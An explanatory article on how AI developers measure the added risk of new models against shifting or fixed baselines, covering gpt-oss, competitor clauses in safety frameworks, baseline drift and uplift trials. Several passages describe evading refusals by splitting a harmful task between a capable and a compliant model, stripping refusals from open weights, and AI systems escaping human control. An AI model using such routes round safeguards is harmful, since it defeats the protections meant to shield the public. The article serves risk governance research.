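# Fixed reference points for judging the added risk of new AI models

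## What marginal risk is and what it can be measured against

Marginal risk is the risk that a new AI model adds compared with a stated baseline, which may be a set of tools, a group of people or the state of the world at some date. Absolute risk is the total risk that remains, regardless of what others have already released. The companies that build the most capable models increasingly rely on marginal risk to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, but the result depends on the baseline, and the companies do not use a common one.

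OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how the choice of reference point can change a release decision. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and nobody can undo the release. Before publishing it, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a well-funded attacker might get out of it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared this copy with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and concluded that the release carried "minimal marginal risk". On one set of outside biology tests, the copy scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model, and the real gap may be smaller because the rivals received no such training. The copy also passed the human expert baseline on a test of long written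 answers about biological threats, though it fell short on finding errors in laboratory protocols. A developer that considered only how much the model adds beyond its rivals would release it, but one that refused to publish the weights of any model that beats experts on such a test would not.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company based its decision both on the comparison with rival models and on whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to "High" capability, a level set in its own rules. Its internal safety advisers concluded that attackers could not. This second test is also comparative, because in biology a model counts as High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", that is, help beyond what they would otherwise have. Outsiders cannot tell how far below High gpt-oss fell. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the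 method of these experiments, reported that OpenAI had published no clear criteria for High capability and did not share its internal thresholds. METR also noted that o3, an earlier model that OpenAI placed below High, beat expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations.

OpenAI's rules are an example of a safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing models and deciding which safeguards they need. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as misuse filters and protection of the model's weights from theft. METR introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had one, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues from the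 Centre for the Governance of AI. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. For models at that level, Anthropic promises classifiers that block dangerous requests, continual testing for ways around them, and extra security controls.

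Such thresholds describe uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with a model over what they can do with the comparison tools. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue that harmful uplift should become a core safety metric, measured against "conventional tools". Developers' thresholds are often less definite. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that all current biological thresholds describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so developers must judge for themselves how much uplift meets the threshold.

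Uplift concerns a person's ability, whereas marginal risk concerns the harm that may follow from it. If R(B) is the risk in a baseline world B, and R(B + m) is the risk once model m is added to that world, then the marginal risk of m is R(B + m) − R(B). In an invented example, the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1% in a world without AI models and would be 2.8% if m were the only model. The models already released have raised it to 2.9%, and adding m raises it to 3%. The marginal risk of m is then 1.8 percentage points against a world without AI models and 0.1 points against the current world. The absolute risk after m is added to the current world is 3%, whichever baseline is used to measure marginal risk.

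### Why developers measure differences

The usual reason for preferring the marginal measure, given by Williams and colleagues, is that the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, and there is little evidence about them. A comparison can still be informative when both quantities are uncertain. Nuclear engineers can often start from the historical failure rates of components. AI developers have no such record, as the Frontier Model Forum observes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), and their numerical estimates often come from consulting experts. But they can give some people a model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task, and compare the results.

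Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar argument about organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Conventional evaluation requires the right answers, which may arrive late, be too expensive or be unknowable, so they assess the new system against the old one. If the replacement is no riskier than the old system, total risk does not rise. That may not hold for a model release, because a newly released model usually joins the models already in use.

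Marginal risk is also a better measure for some dangers than for others. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, usually prefer it where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as an AI system that goes rogue. They add that analysts should state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes a similar distinction. An analyst first estimates the risk of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much language models add. Scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no such earlier risk to start from.

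Even when tests measure the difference a model makes, the overall risk remains hard to estimate. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping novices build weapons was low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later redesign of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months of work, including a well-resourced randomised trial, had produced no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. A trial can show what people accomplish with a model on a set task, but researchers still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and at which other steps they would fail.

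### The debate over open weights

Other industries, such as nuclear energy and transport, used marginal risk before AI developers did. It became more widely used in AI during the debate over open-weight models. In early 2024, the US Commerce Department had orders to report to the president on the benefits and risks of these models, and critics were warning that the models would help people make disinformation, scams and biological weapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that most of the research behind these warnings did not clearly assess what the models added. An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but they pointed out that this information is already on the internet.

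They proposed an analysis in six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second step is to describe the risk that exists without open models, and the third is to describe the defences already in place, from spam filters to criminal law. Fourth, the analyst examines the evidence that open models add to this risk. The last two steps are to judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and to state the uncertainties and assumptions in the analysis.

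Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said that a study with gaps could not on its own show an increase in risk, though it was not necessarily wrong. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. For sexual images of real people, altered without their consent, they judged it considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but users can tune an open image model to a particular person, and many such models run on a phone and need little skill. Both judgements date from February 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences developed.

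They acknowledged that their steps cannot settle a release decision alone, because the steps don't include weighing benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The definition also leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst, since it allows comparison with older technology, with closed models "or other relevant reference points". That choice matters more now that the obvious alternative to a language model is another language model instead of web search.

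### The possible baselines

Williams and colleagues list several baselines for judging a new model, beginning with human performance. This baseline is fairly stable because the release of a rival model can't raise the score of an expert who works without AI. But comparing a model with an expert measures how capable the model is, not how much risk it adds. A model might match a virologist on a written test without making a novice much more dangerous, or score lower and still help the novice a great deal. Human scores can also be missing. Wallace and colleagues had none for their hacking tests and relied on their expectation that a professional would solve most of them.

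Another possible baseline is the state of the world at an earlier date, for example the models available in 2023. This baseline also stays fixed once the developer sets it, although the real threats keep changing, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

A developer can also compare a new model with its own previous one. The UK's AI Security Institute made this comparison when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The comparison is convenient and can reveal a sudden jump in ability, but the reference point advances with every release.

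The last baseline on the list is a competitor's model, as in the gpt-oss decision. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks refer to this baseline, explicitly or by implication. Some contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards because another developer has released a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues consider this unusual compared with other industries, and write that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

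These categories leave details open. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a baseline that contains current AI systems should include the company's own systems or only its competitors', and whether it should include systems that competitors are expected to release. Counting expected systems could lead each company to behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet searches, and suggests that other language models could be the better comparison for a particular release. But it also warns that using existing models as a baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially.

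### Baselines with and without AI

The warning applies to any baseline that moves to include each newly released model. In a workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (also known as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*), Chen and Alaga (2025) divide baselines into two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, whether from a competitor or the same developer. They worry that under post-AI baselines, the risk each model adds may look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable, a process known as baseline drift.

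The label "pre-AI" is imprecise. Chen and Alaga's example is a world with only 2023-level technology, but people in 2023 already had capable chatbots and, from March, the leaked or shared weights of Meta's first LLaMA model. Uplift measured against a 2023 baseline may therefore differ from uplift measured against a world with no AI.

Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that developers do not consistently say which kind of baseline they use. Amazon's framework, for example, refers to uplift beyond "existing tools", which might or might not include other companies' models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's 2025 framework used both kinds, with a fixed 2023 baseline for assessing a model's dangers before safeguards and an allowance for rivals' conduct when deciding on the safeguards themselves. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline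 they use, disclose more about the factors that drive risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline would take little effort, yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes developers as using different baselines.

A stated baseline can still move with later releases unless a rule fixes it, which makes it an anchored baseline. Developers can anchor the comparison with a control group or a date. A no-AI control group is the participants in an uplift study who do the same task as the others but without AI models. A dated snapshot is a baseline made of the tools, models or rate of progress that existed on a named date. An absolute cap, used alongside the marginal test, is a limit on total risk that no release may cause the total to exceed, however little risk that release adds.

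## How a moving baseline lets total risk grow

Total risk can rise under a moving baseline even when every developer follows its own rules. The Frontier Model Forum calls this baseline drift "risk creep".

Formulas make it easier to see which rules have this weakness. Companies write their rules in words, so these formulas are simplified and do not come from any company's framework. Let R(S) be the total risk, such as the yearly chance of a catastrophe, when the set of models S is available. Let S₀ be the set available at the anchor date, m the new model, d the largest increase the rule allows, and C a ceiling on total risk. A release might have to pass one of four tests.

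| Test | Condition for release | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | R(S + m) − R(S) ≤ d | Today's world with m and without it |
| Fixed, per model | R(S₀ + m) − R(S₀) ≤ d | The anchor-date world with m and without it |
| Fixed, cumulative | R(S + m) − R(S₀) ≤ d | Today's world with m and the anchor-date world |
| Cap | R(S + m) ≤ C | Today's world with m and a ceiling |

In the per-model test, the evaluator treats m as the only release since the anchor date. The cumulative test counts every release since that date, so m can fail because of risk other models have already added.

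The cumulative test is the same rule as the cap when C = R(S₀) + d, because adding R(S₀) to both sides of the test gives R(S + m) ≤ R(S₀) + d. If the starting risk is 1% and the allowance is 0.5 percentage points, both rules limit total risk to 1.5%.

The two tests match only while the rest of the world stays unchanged. Suppose laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, and the risk would now be 2% even if only the anchor-date models existed. An evaluator who recalculates R(S₀) under the new conditions would permit a total of 2.5%. The total would already exceed a cap of 1.5% before anyone released another model. Better vaccines would lower the total that the cumulative test permits, but would let new models add more risk under the cap.

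### Ten small releases

This example uses invented figures. Risk starts at 1% a year, d is 0.5 points, and each release adds 0.4 points.

| Release | Total yearly risk if it goes ahead | Added to the world just before (limit 0.5) | Added since the anchor date (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.4 | 4.0 |

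All ten releases pass the moving test, and the yearly risk reaches 5%. At that level, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 40%, compared with about 10% at the starting level. The cumulative test allows the first release but stops the second, because it would raise the yearly risk to 0.8 points above its level at the anchor date. A 1.5% cap on yearly risk also stops the second release.

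The result of the per-model test depends on why the risk rises. If each model is a little more capable than the one before, and attackers always use the most capable one, the second model adds 0.8 points when judged alone against the anchor date, and fails. If the ten models are instead equally capable and each attracts new users, each adds 0.4 points. Every model passes because the evaluator leaves the other nine out of the calculation, yet the total still reaches 5%. This kind of fixed baseline catches rising capability but does not stop risk that grows with the number of models or users.

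The result of the moving test also depends on how a developer divides an increase in risk among releases. A single model that adds 0.9 points fails, but two successive releases that add 0.45 points each pass and reach the same total. Frequent releases therefore make the test easier to pass. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company can now develop and deploy better models "more often than ever".

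With a fixed allowance, total risk rises by at most d per release. If the allowance is a share of the current risk, growth becomes exponential. At a tenth per release, for example, a 1% risk becomes about 2.6% after ten releases and about 10.8% after twenty-five. Risk can also grow faster because developers release more models each year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, mentions this increase in releases in its warning about exponential growth.

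Imprecise measurement makes the problem worse. Raman and colleagues advise developers to identify, at a minimum, "substantial" increases in marginal risk, and they define substantial as greater than detectable. A developer that compares each model with the previous one might find no such increase ten times in a row. Comparing the tenth model with the baseline from the anchor date would capture the accumulated change in capability, which is larger and so easier to detect.

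### The case for a moving baseline

The argument for a moving baseline starts from what a developer can change. Suppose one company has published the weights of a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A second company offers an equally capable model only through its own servers, and could add classifiers that block dangerous questions. An attacker blocked by the classifiers could download the first company's model, remove any refusals and use it instead. If the two models are interchangeable, adding the classifiers does not change total risk.

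The classifiers still get in the way of some legitimate biologists, and the engineers who maintain them have less time for other protections. Customers who tire of refusals may move to the unprotected model, which rewards the company that took less care. A per-model test ignores the first company's model, so it could require the second company to use classifiers despite these drawbacks.

The second company also could not bring back the anchor-date world by withholding its own model, since nobody can recall the published weights. Its decision changes the risk by R(S + m) − R(S), the quantity in the moving test. A fixed comparison can hold a company responsible for risk that it did not cause and cannot remove. Once total risk has passed a cap, the cap can even block a helpful release, such as a defensive model that would lower the risk from 5% to 4.9%.

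As a precedent from biosecurity research, Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low, while a new pathogen would raise more concern. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, work under strict regulation.

A weakness of the argument, even when its facts are right, is that it can excuse every company at once. If five companies offer interchangeable unsafe models, each can truthfully say that its model adds no risk beyond that of the other four. Yet the risk would fall if all five added safeguards. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would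 hold all five liable. The researchers suggest that AI companies could face a similar legal risk, especially a company that adds safeguards and later weakens them, because it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

### The competitor clauses

By October 2025, six companies had put some version of this reasoning into their safety frameworks. The versions differ in how explicit they are and in how much the company must show before it can relax its safeguards.

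Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company added a much broader clause, which it kept in the May 2025 version. The clause applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic replaced that version when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, but it can still rely heavily on an argument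 about marginal risk if its board and a separate oversight trust approve.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, is more demanding. To lower its safeguards, the company must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. The clause sets no condition for raising the safeguards again.

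OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a formal adjustment publicly. It makes no specific promise to disclose this routine judgement, though it says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause appears to remain in force.

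Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still lets the company consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether a model with dangerous misuse capabilities is safe enough to deploy. The company reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

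Google DeepMind also may accept its existing protection against theft of a model's weights if this matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks. If every developer followed this rule, each could justify its security by pointing to the others. The company does not list rivals' safeguards among its considerations for deploying models that could speed up AI research, where it is concerned that a model might pursue its own goals. Another unsafe model of that kind is less likely to be a harmless substitute for an existing one.

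Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, relied most heavily on uniqueness. A model reached the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this definition could let two equally dangerous models each stay below the threshold because the other existed. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

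Meta has since dropped most of this wording in its revised *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the revised framework, a model reaches the High threshold if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Several models can contribute substantially to the same scenario, so the existence of a dangerous rival model no longer keeps Meta's model out of the category. If a model reaches the High threshold, Meta must reduce the risk to its "moderate or lower" level before deployment. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one of the two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold. Meta still tests comparable models from other companies and plans to publish the results as context for its own.

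Microsoft's framework of February 2025 counts the uplift a model provides beyond "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. The word "currently" makes this a moving baseline, because each new open-weight release becomes part of it. Amazon's framework from the same month gives only internet search as an example of "existing tools", so the ambiguity noted earlier remains. Williams and colleagues quoted this wording in October 2025, and either company may have revised it since.

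OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use a fixed baseline in another part of their frameworks, where each defines at least some dangers by comparison with a world without recent AI models. A model can therefore count as dangerous even if its rivals are just as dangerous. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind can still compare a model with its rivals when choosing safeguards, which affect how much risk the release adds.

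### What a company would have to verify

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards must show that another model has passed a capability threshold, that this model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. They found that the frameworks do not explain how companies establish these points.

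A company can easily overestimate a rival's model. Public claims about the model may be incomplete or exaggerated, and developers often use tests whose results are not comparable. Even a developer with full access to a model may be unsure what it can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still trying to determine whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger safeguards.

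A rival's safeguards are also hard to judge. Developers keep some protections confidential, and an outsider who sees only the model's answers may miss others. Two companies can use different methods and be equally well protected. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, and that competitive pressure may encourage them to think poorly of their rivals'.

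These difficulties are greatest when the rival's model is closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model, test it thoroughly and try to remove its refusals. Even so, when OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, it probably underestimated them. That error makes a release look riskier than it is. Williams and colleagues worry mainly about the opposite error, in which companies overestimate their rivals.

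Suppose a company has correctly identified an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Whether the company can relax its own safeguards without raising misuse risk depends on three further conditions.

This reasoning assumes that attackers know about the other model. Williams and colleagues question this assumption because information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, and people may choose a well-known model over a more dangerous one. In a hypothetical group of 100 would-be attackers, if only 30 know about an obscure unsafe model, weaker safeguards on a famous one could give the other 70 help they would not otherwise have found.

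Switching to the other model must also be easy. Williams and colleagues expect it to be easy in most cases, but not all. Moving from a chatbot on a website to an open-weight model may require powerful hardware and the skill to set up and run the model. Some attackers may manage this easily, while others may give up or stay with the product they already use.

Williams and colleagues think the last condition, that attackers gain nothing from using the two models together, is unlikely to hold. They cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied attackers who divide a harmful task into parts. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but plainly malicious parts to a weaker model that does not. In some experiments, a person divided the task. In others,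 the weaker model wrote harmless questions for the stronger one and used the answers to complete the task. Jones and colleagues tried this with vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets, and the combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone.

Jones and colleagues' results are good evidence that testing models one at a time can miss some of the risk. They are weaker evidence about the situation in a competitor clause, where two models have similar capabilities and weak safeguards. Two such models would still help an attacker more than one if they had different strengths, but the study mainly paired a capable model with a compliant one. Meta says it may test how attackers could divide a task between its model and others.

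Two models may be more dangerous together than the sum of their separate effects. The per-model test misses this extra danger because the evaluator adds only one of the models to the anchor-date world. The moving and cumulative tests can include it, provided the evaluator tests the new model alongside existing ones.

Some risks increase with use even if no attacker is involved. A chatbot can give bad medical advice or worsen a user's mental illness, and that user is harmed whether or not another company's chatbot would have done the same to someone else. If a second company weakens its protections, more people are exposed. Williams and colleagues therefore think the argument from substitution fits such accidents poorly.

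They consider a moving baseline even less suitable for judging the risk of AI systems escaping human control. If one unsafe model carries a 1% chance of loss of control, two independent models carry a combined chance of almost 2%. The figure could be higher if escaped systems shared code or strategies, or made each other's behaviour worse.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could decline. One is a "race to the bottom", in which one developer abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The least careful company then sets the standard for the industry. The competitor clauses make this easier because each gives a company an approved reason to respond to a competitor's decision. Meta, for example, counted benefits as well as risks when it decided how to release models below its critical threshold.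 Williams and colleagues point out that this could have led Meta to release a model with lighter safeguards, which other companies could then have used to justify lowering theirs.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would limit a race of this kind. If every company made the same promise and kept it, safeguards could fall towards the level of the weakest developer's, but not below it. A single company that hadn't made the promise could still lower that minimum for everyone by weakening its own safeguards. The promise also concerns the strength of safeguards, so it does not prevent risk from growing if they stay the same while models become more capable.

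The ten-release example describes the gradual decline. Each company adds an amount of risk that seems small, and nobody is responsible for the total. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and think it plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors total risk. A slow decline in standards might provoke little public reaction until an incident revealed it, whereas a sudden collapse would attract attention.

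The evidence for both is indirect. Williams and colleagues analysed the wording of company policies and the incentives it creates, not cases in which a company had used a competitor clause. The brief acknowledges that companies also have reasons to keep strong safeguards. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a company that is ahead of future regulation may have more influence over it. But the drift can happen without anyone invoking a clause, as long as each developer compares its new model with the latest ones and accepts a small increase in risk.

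### Releases that nobody can withdraw

Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new language model with others already available can be useful, but they object to making this the only comparison, especially for open-weight models. If releasing a closed model turns out to be a mistake, the company can quickly remove it from the set S in the formulas by cutting off access through its servers. An open-weight release, however, adds to S permanently.

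They conclude that a developer should not justify a new open-weight release by comparing it with its own previous one, a practice they call a "slippery slope". They also reject comparisons with every model on the market, because some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards and can cause significant harm. For open-weight releases, they suggest setting capability limits well below the level of human experts, for example halfway to that level. That reference point would not rise when a rival released a better model.

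This reply only partly answers the case for a moving baseline. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available and no one can withdraw it, a second one may add little misuse risk. The reply is more persuasive when the new model is slightly better than the old one, which is the usual reason for releasing it. Even if the small gap in biology between gpt-oss and DeepSeek's model came partly from extra training, the next open-weight developer can now use gpt-oss as its baseline. A few such steps could lead to the release of a model that nobody would have released in a single step.

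Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, try to assess a model's added risk while also tracking total risk. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They recommend comparing an open-weight release with existing tools and closed models, and they argue that it adds little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Under the framework, models that exceed the best closed models should receive the most intensive testing, including outside audits, while models well below that level need only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation.

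The baseline in this arrangement moves as the best closed models improve, so an open-weight model with a given level of dangerous capability can pass from the strictest category to the lightest without becoming safer. A closed model is also an imperfect comparison because its safeguards may block help that an attacker could get from open weights. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can compound across releases even when each looks acceptable. They advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release, but the review has no fixed starting point or limit on total risk.

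### A moving baseline that does not drift

A European railway rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", has a moving baseline but does not have this problem. According to the definition that Williams and colleagues quote, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

Under GAMAB, the baseline moves whenever a better system enters service, but it can only move towards greater safety. Suppose an old signalling system has a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, again an invented figure. Its replacement may have a risk of 1% or less. If the replacement's risk is 0.8%, that becomes the limit for the next system. Ten replacements cannot raise the risk above 1%, because GAMAB permits no increase at any step. Risk can drift upwards only if the baseline moves and the rule allows some increase at each step.

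A rail operator usually retires the old signalling system when it installs a new one. But AI developers often leave older models available, and they can't withdraw open-weight models once people have downloaded them. If the rule only requires each new model to be no more dangerous than an existing one, ten equally dangerous models could all pass, and total risk could still grow with the number of models and users. Similarly, a country that opens many new railway lines may have more accidents even if every line is as safe as the old ones.

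The stricter version applies the rule to the total, so that R(S + m) may not exceed R(S). This is the moving test with d set to zero. New releases could not raise total risk, but developers could not release even a very useful model if it added any risk. A model could pass only if attackers would find it no more helpful than existing models, or if its benefits for defence outweighed its dangers. The evaluator would also need tests sensitive enough to detect small increases. If "no increase" meant only that a test had failed to find one, each release could in practice add risk up to the test's margin of error, and total risk could drift upward again.

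## How a control group without AI fixes the comparison

A control group without AI keeps the comparison fixed because its results depend on its members' own abilities and the websites, textbooks and search engines they are allowed to use, not on which models other companies have released. In the formulas for the four release tests, comparing a model with this group is a per-model comparison in which S₀ contains no models.

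Anthropic recommends a control group without AI because researchers should compare an AI model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. That reason is weaker now that the most accessible alternative is often another language model. A better reason is that results from different years stay comparable, as long as researchers also keep the task and the kind of participant the same.

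### The steps of an uplift study

Testing whether volunteers could carry out a biological attack would be unethical, so researchers first choose a task that stands in for the harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends deriving the measure of uplift from an explicit model of the risk. If the model assumes that novices are held back by a lack of hands-on skill, for example, laboratory work is a better test than a written quiz. A task that nearly everyone completes or nearly everyone fails reveals little about whether AI helps. In the pilot study that the paper describes, volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol, which left little room for an AI system to improve on their results.

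OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 with five written research tasks, one for each stage from having the idea for a biological weapon to releasing it. Because the tasks were separate, specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific could write marking schemes with correct answers. But this also meant that no participant had to join the stages into a single plan.

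Researchers then recruit people whose knowledge resembles that of the attackers they have in mind. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of an unreleased model at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge. Participants in the biology part needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the field. The team invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios.

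Random assignment spreads talent and prior knowledge roughly evenly between the groups, but in a trial with eight or ten people per group, one unusually able participant can noticeably shift the average. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants at the research organisation Active Site. An independent statistician made the assignments, which were hidden from nearly all the staff, and the two groups were well balanced at the start.

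Participants can also act as their own controls. In Gupta and colleagues' study, some volunteers wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. But no group revised its plan without the model, so part of any improvement may come from the extra day's work.

Both groups normally have the internet, and only the treatment group also has the model. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, researchers still have many choices to make about the control group, and AI features in search engines can give that group some help from AI. The treatment group often gets a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI gave its expert participants a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, and Anthropic does something similar. The result then shows how much help the safeguards have to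 block. If they work, users of the released product will get less help than the treatment group did.

Hong and colleagues also gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning the groups, so that the training could not create a difference between them.

Time limits vary from a few hours to two months. OpenAI held supervised five-hour sessions. It acknowledged that a real attacker could take much longer, although only two of its 100 participants ran out of time. Hong and colleagues' volunteers worked in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks.

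Scorers should not know which participants had access to the model. In Gupta and colleagues' study, at least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations scored each plan, and another expert joined when the scores differed widely. Hong and colleagues relied less on judgement, because instruments could measure most of what their participants produced.

The developer then compares the result with a threshold, which it should set before seeing the data. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if at least one measure of plan quality rose by 10% or more of its scale and the rise was statistically significant. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Of the four weapon scenarios, only the radiological one met the rule. Amazon then trained the model further to address the problem and updated its content filters before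 wider release. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Differences and ratios

Researchers can express uplift as a difference, p − c, or as a ratio, p ÷ c, where p is the success rate with the model and c is the success rate in the control group.

| Control group | Success in the control group | Success with the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
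| No AI | 25% | 60% | 35 points | 2.4 |
| Last year's model | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 |

A developer's rule might require stronger safeguards once uplift reaches 20 points, or a ratio of 2. The developer would then add them after the first comparison but not the second, even though the model and its users are the same in both.

The total effect of successive models is found by adding their differences or multiplying their ratios. Last year's model added 25 percentage points to the success rate, doubling it. The new model adds another 10 points, which multiplies the rate by 1.2. Together they add 35 points and multiply the original rate by 2.4, so a developer that reports only the latest step leaves out most of the increase.

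The difference between the two groups' success rates is closer to risk than their ratio is, because it gives the number of extra successes in a given number of attempts. The ratio depends heavily on how badly the control group does. If the success rate rises from 1% to 4%, the ratio is 4, but there are only three more successes per hundred attempts. Three more could still be alarming if each might start a pandemic, so readers need the control group's score as well as the uplift.

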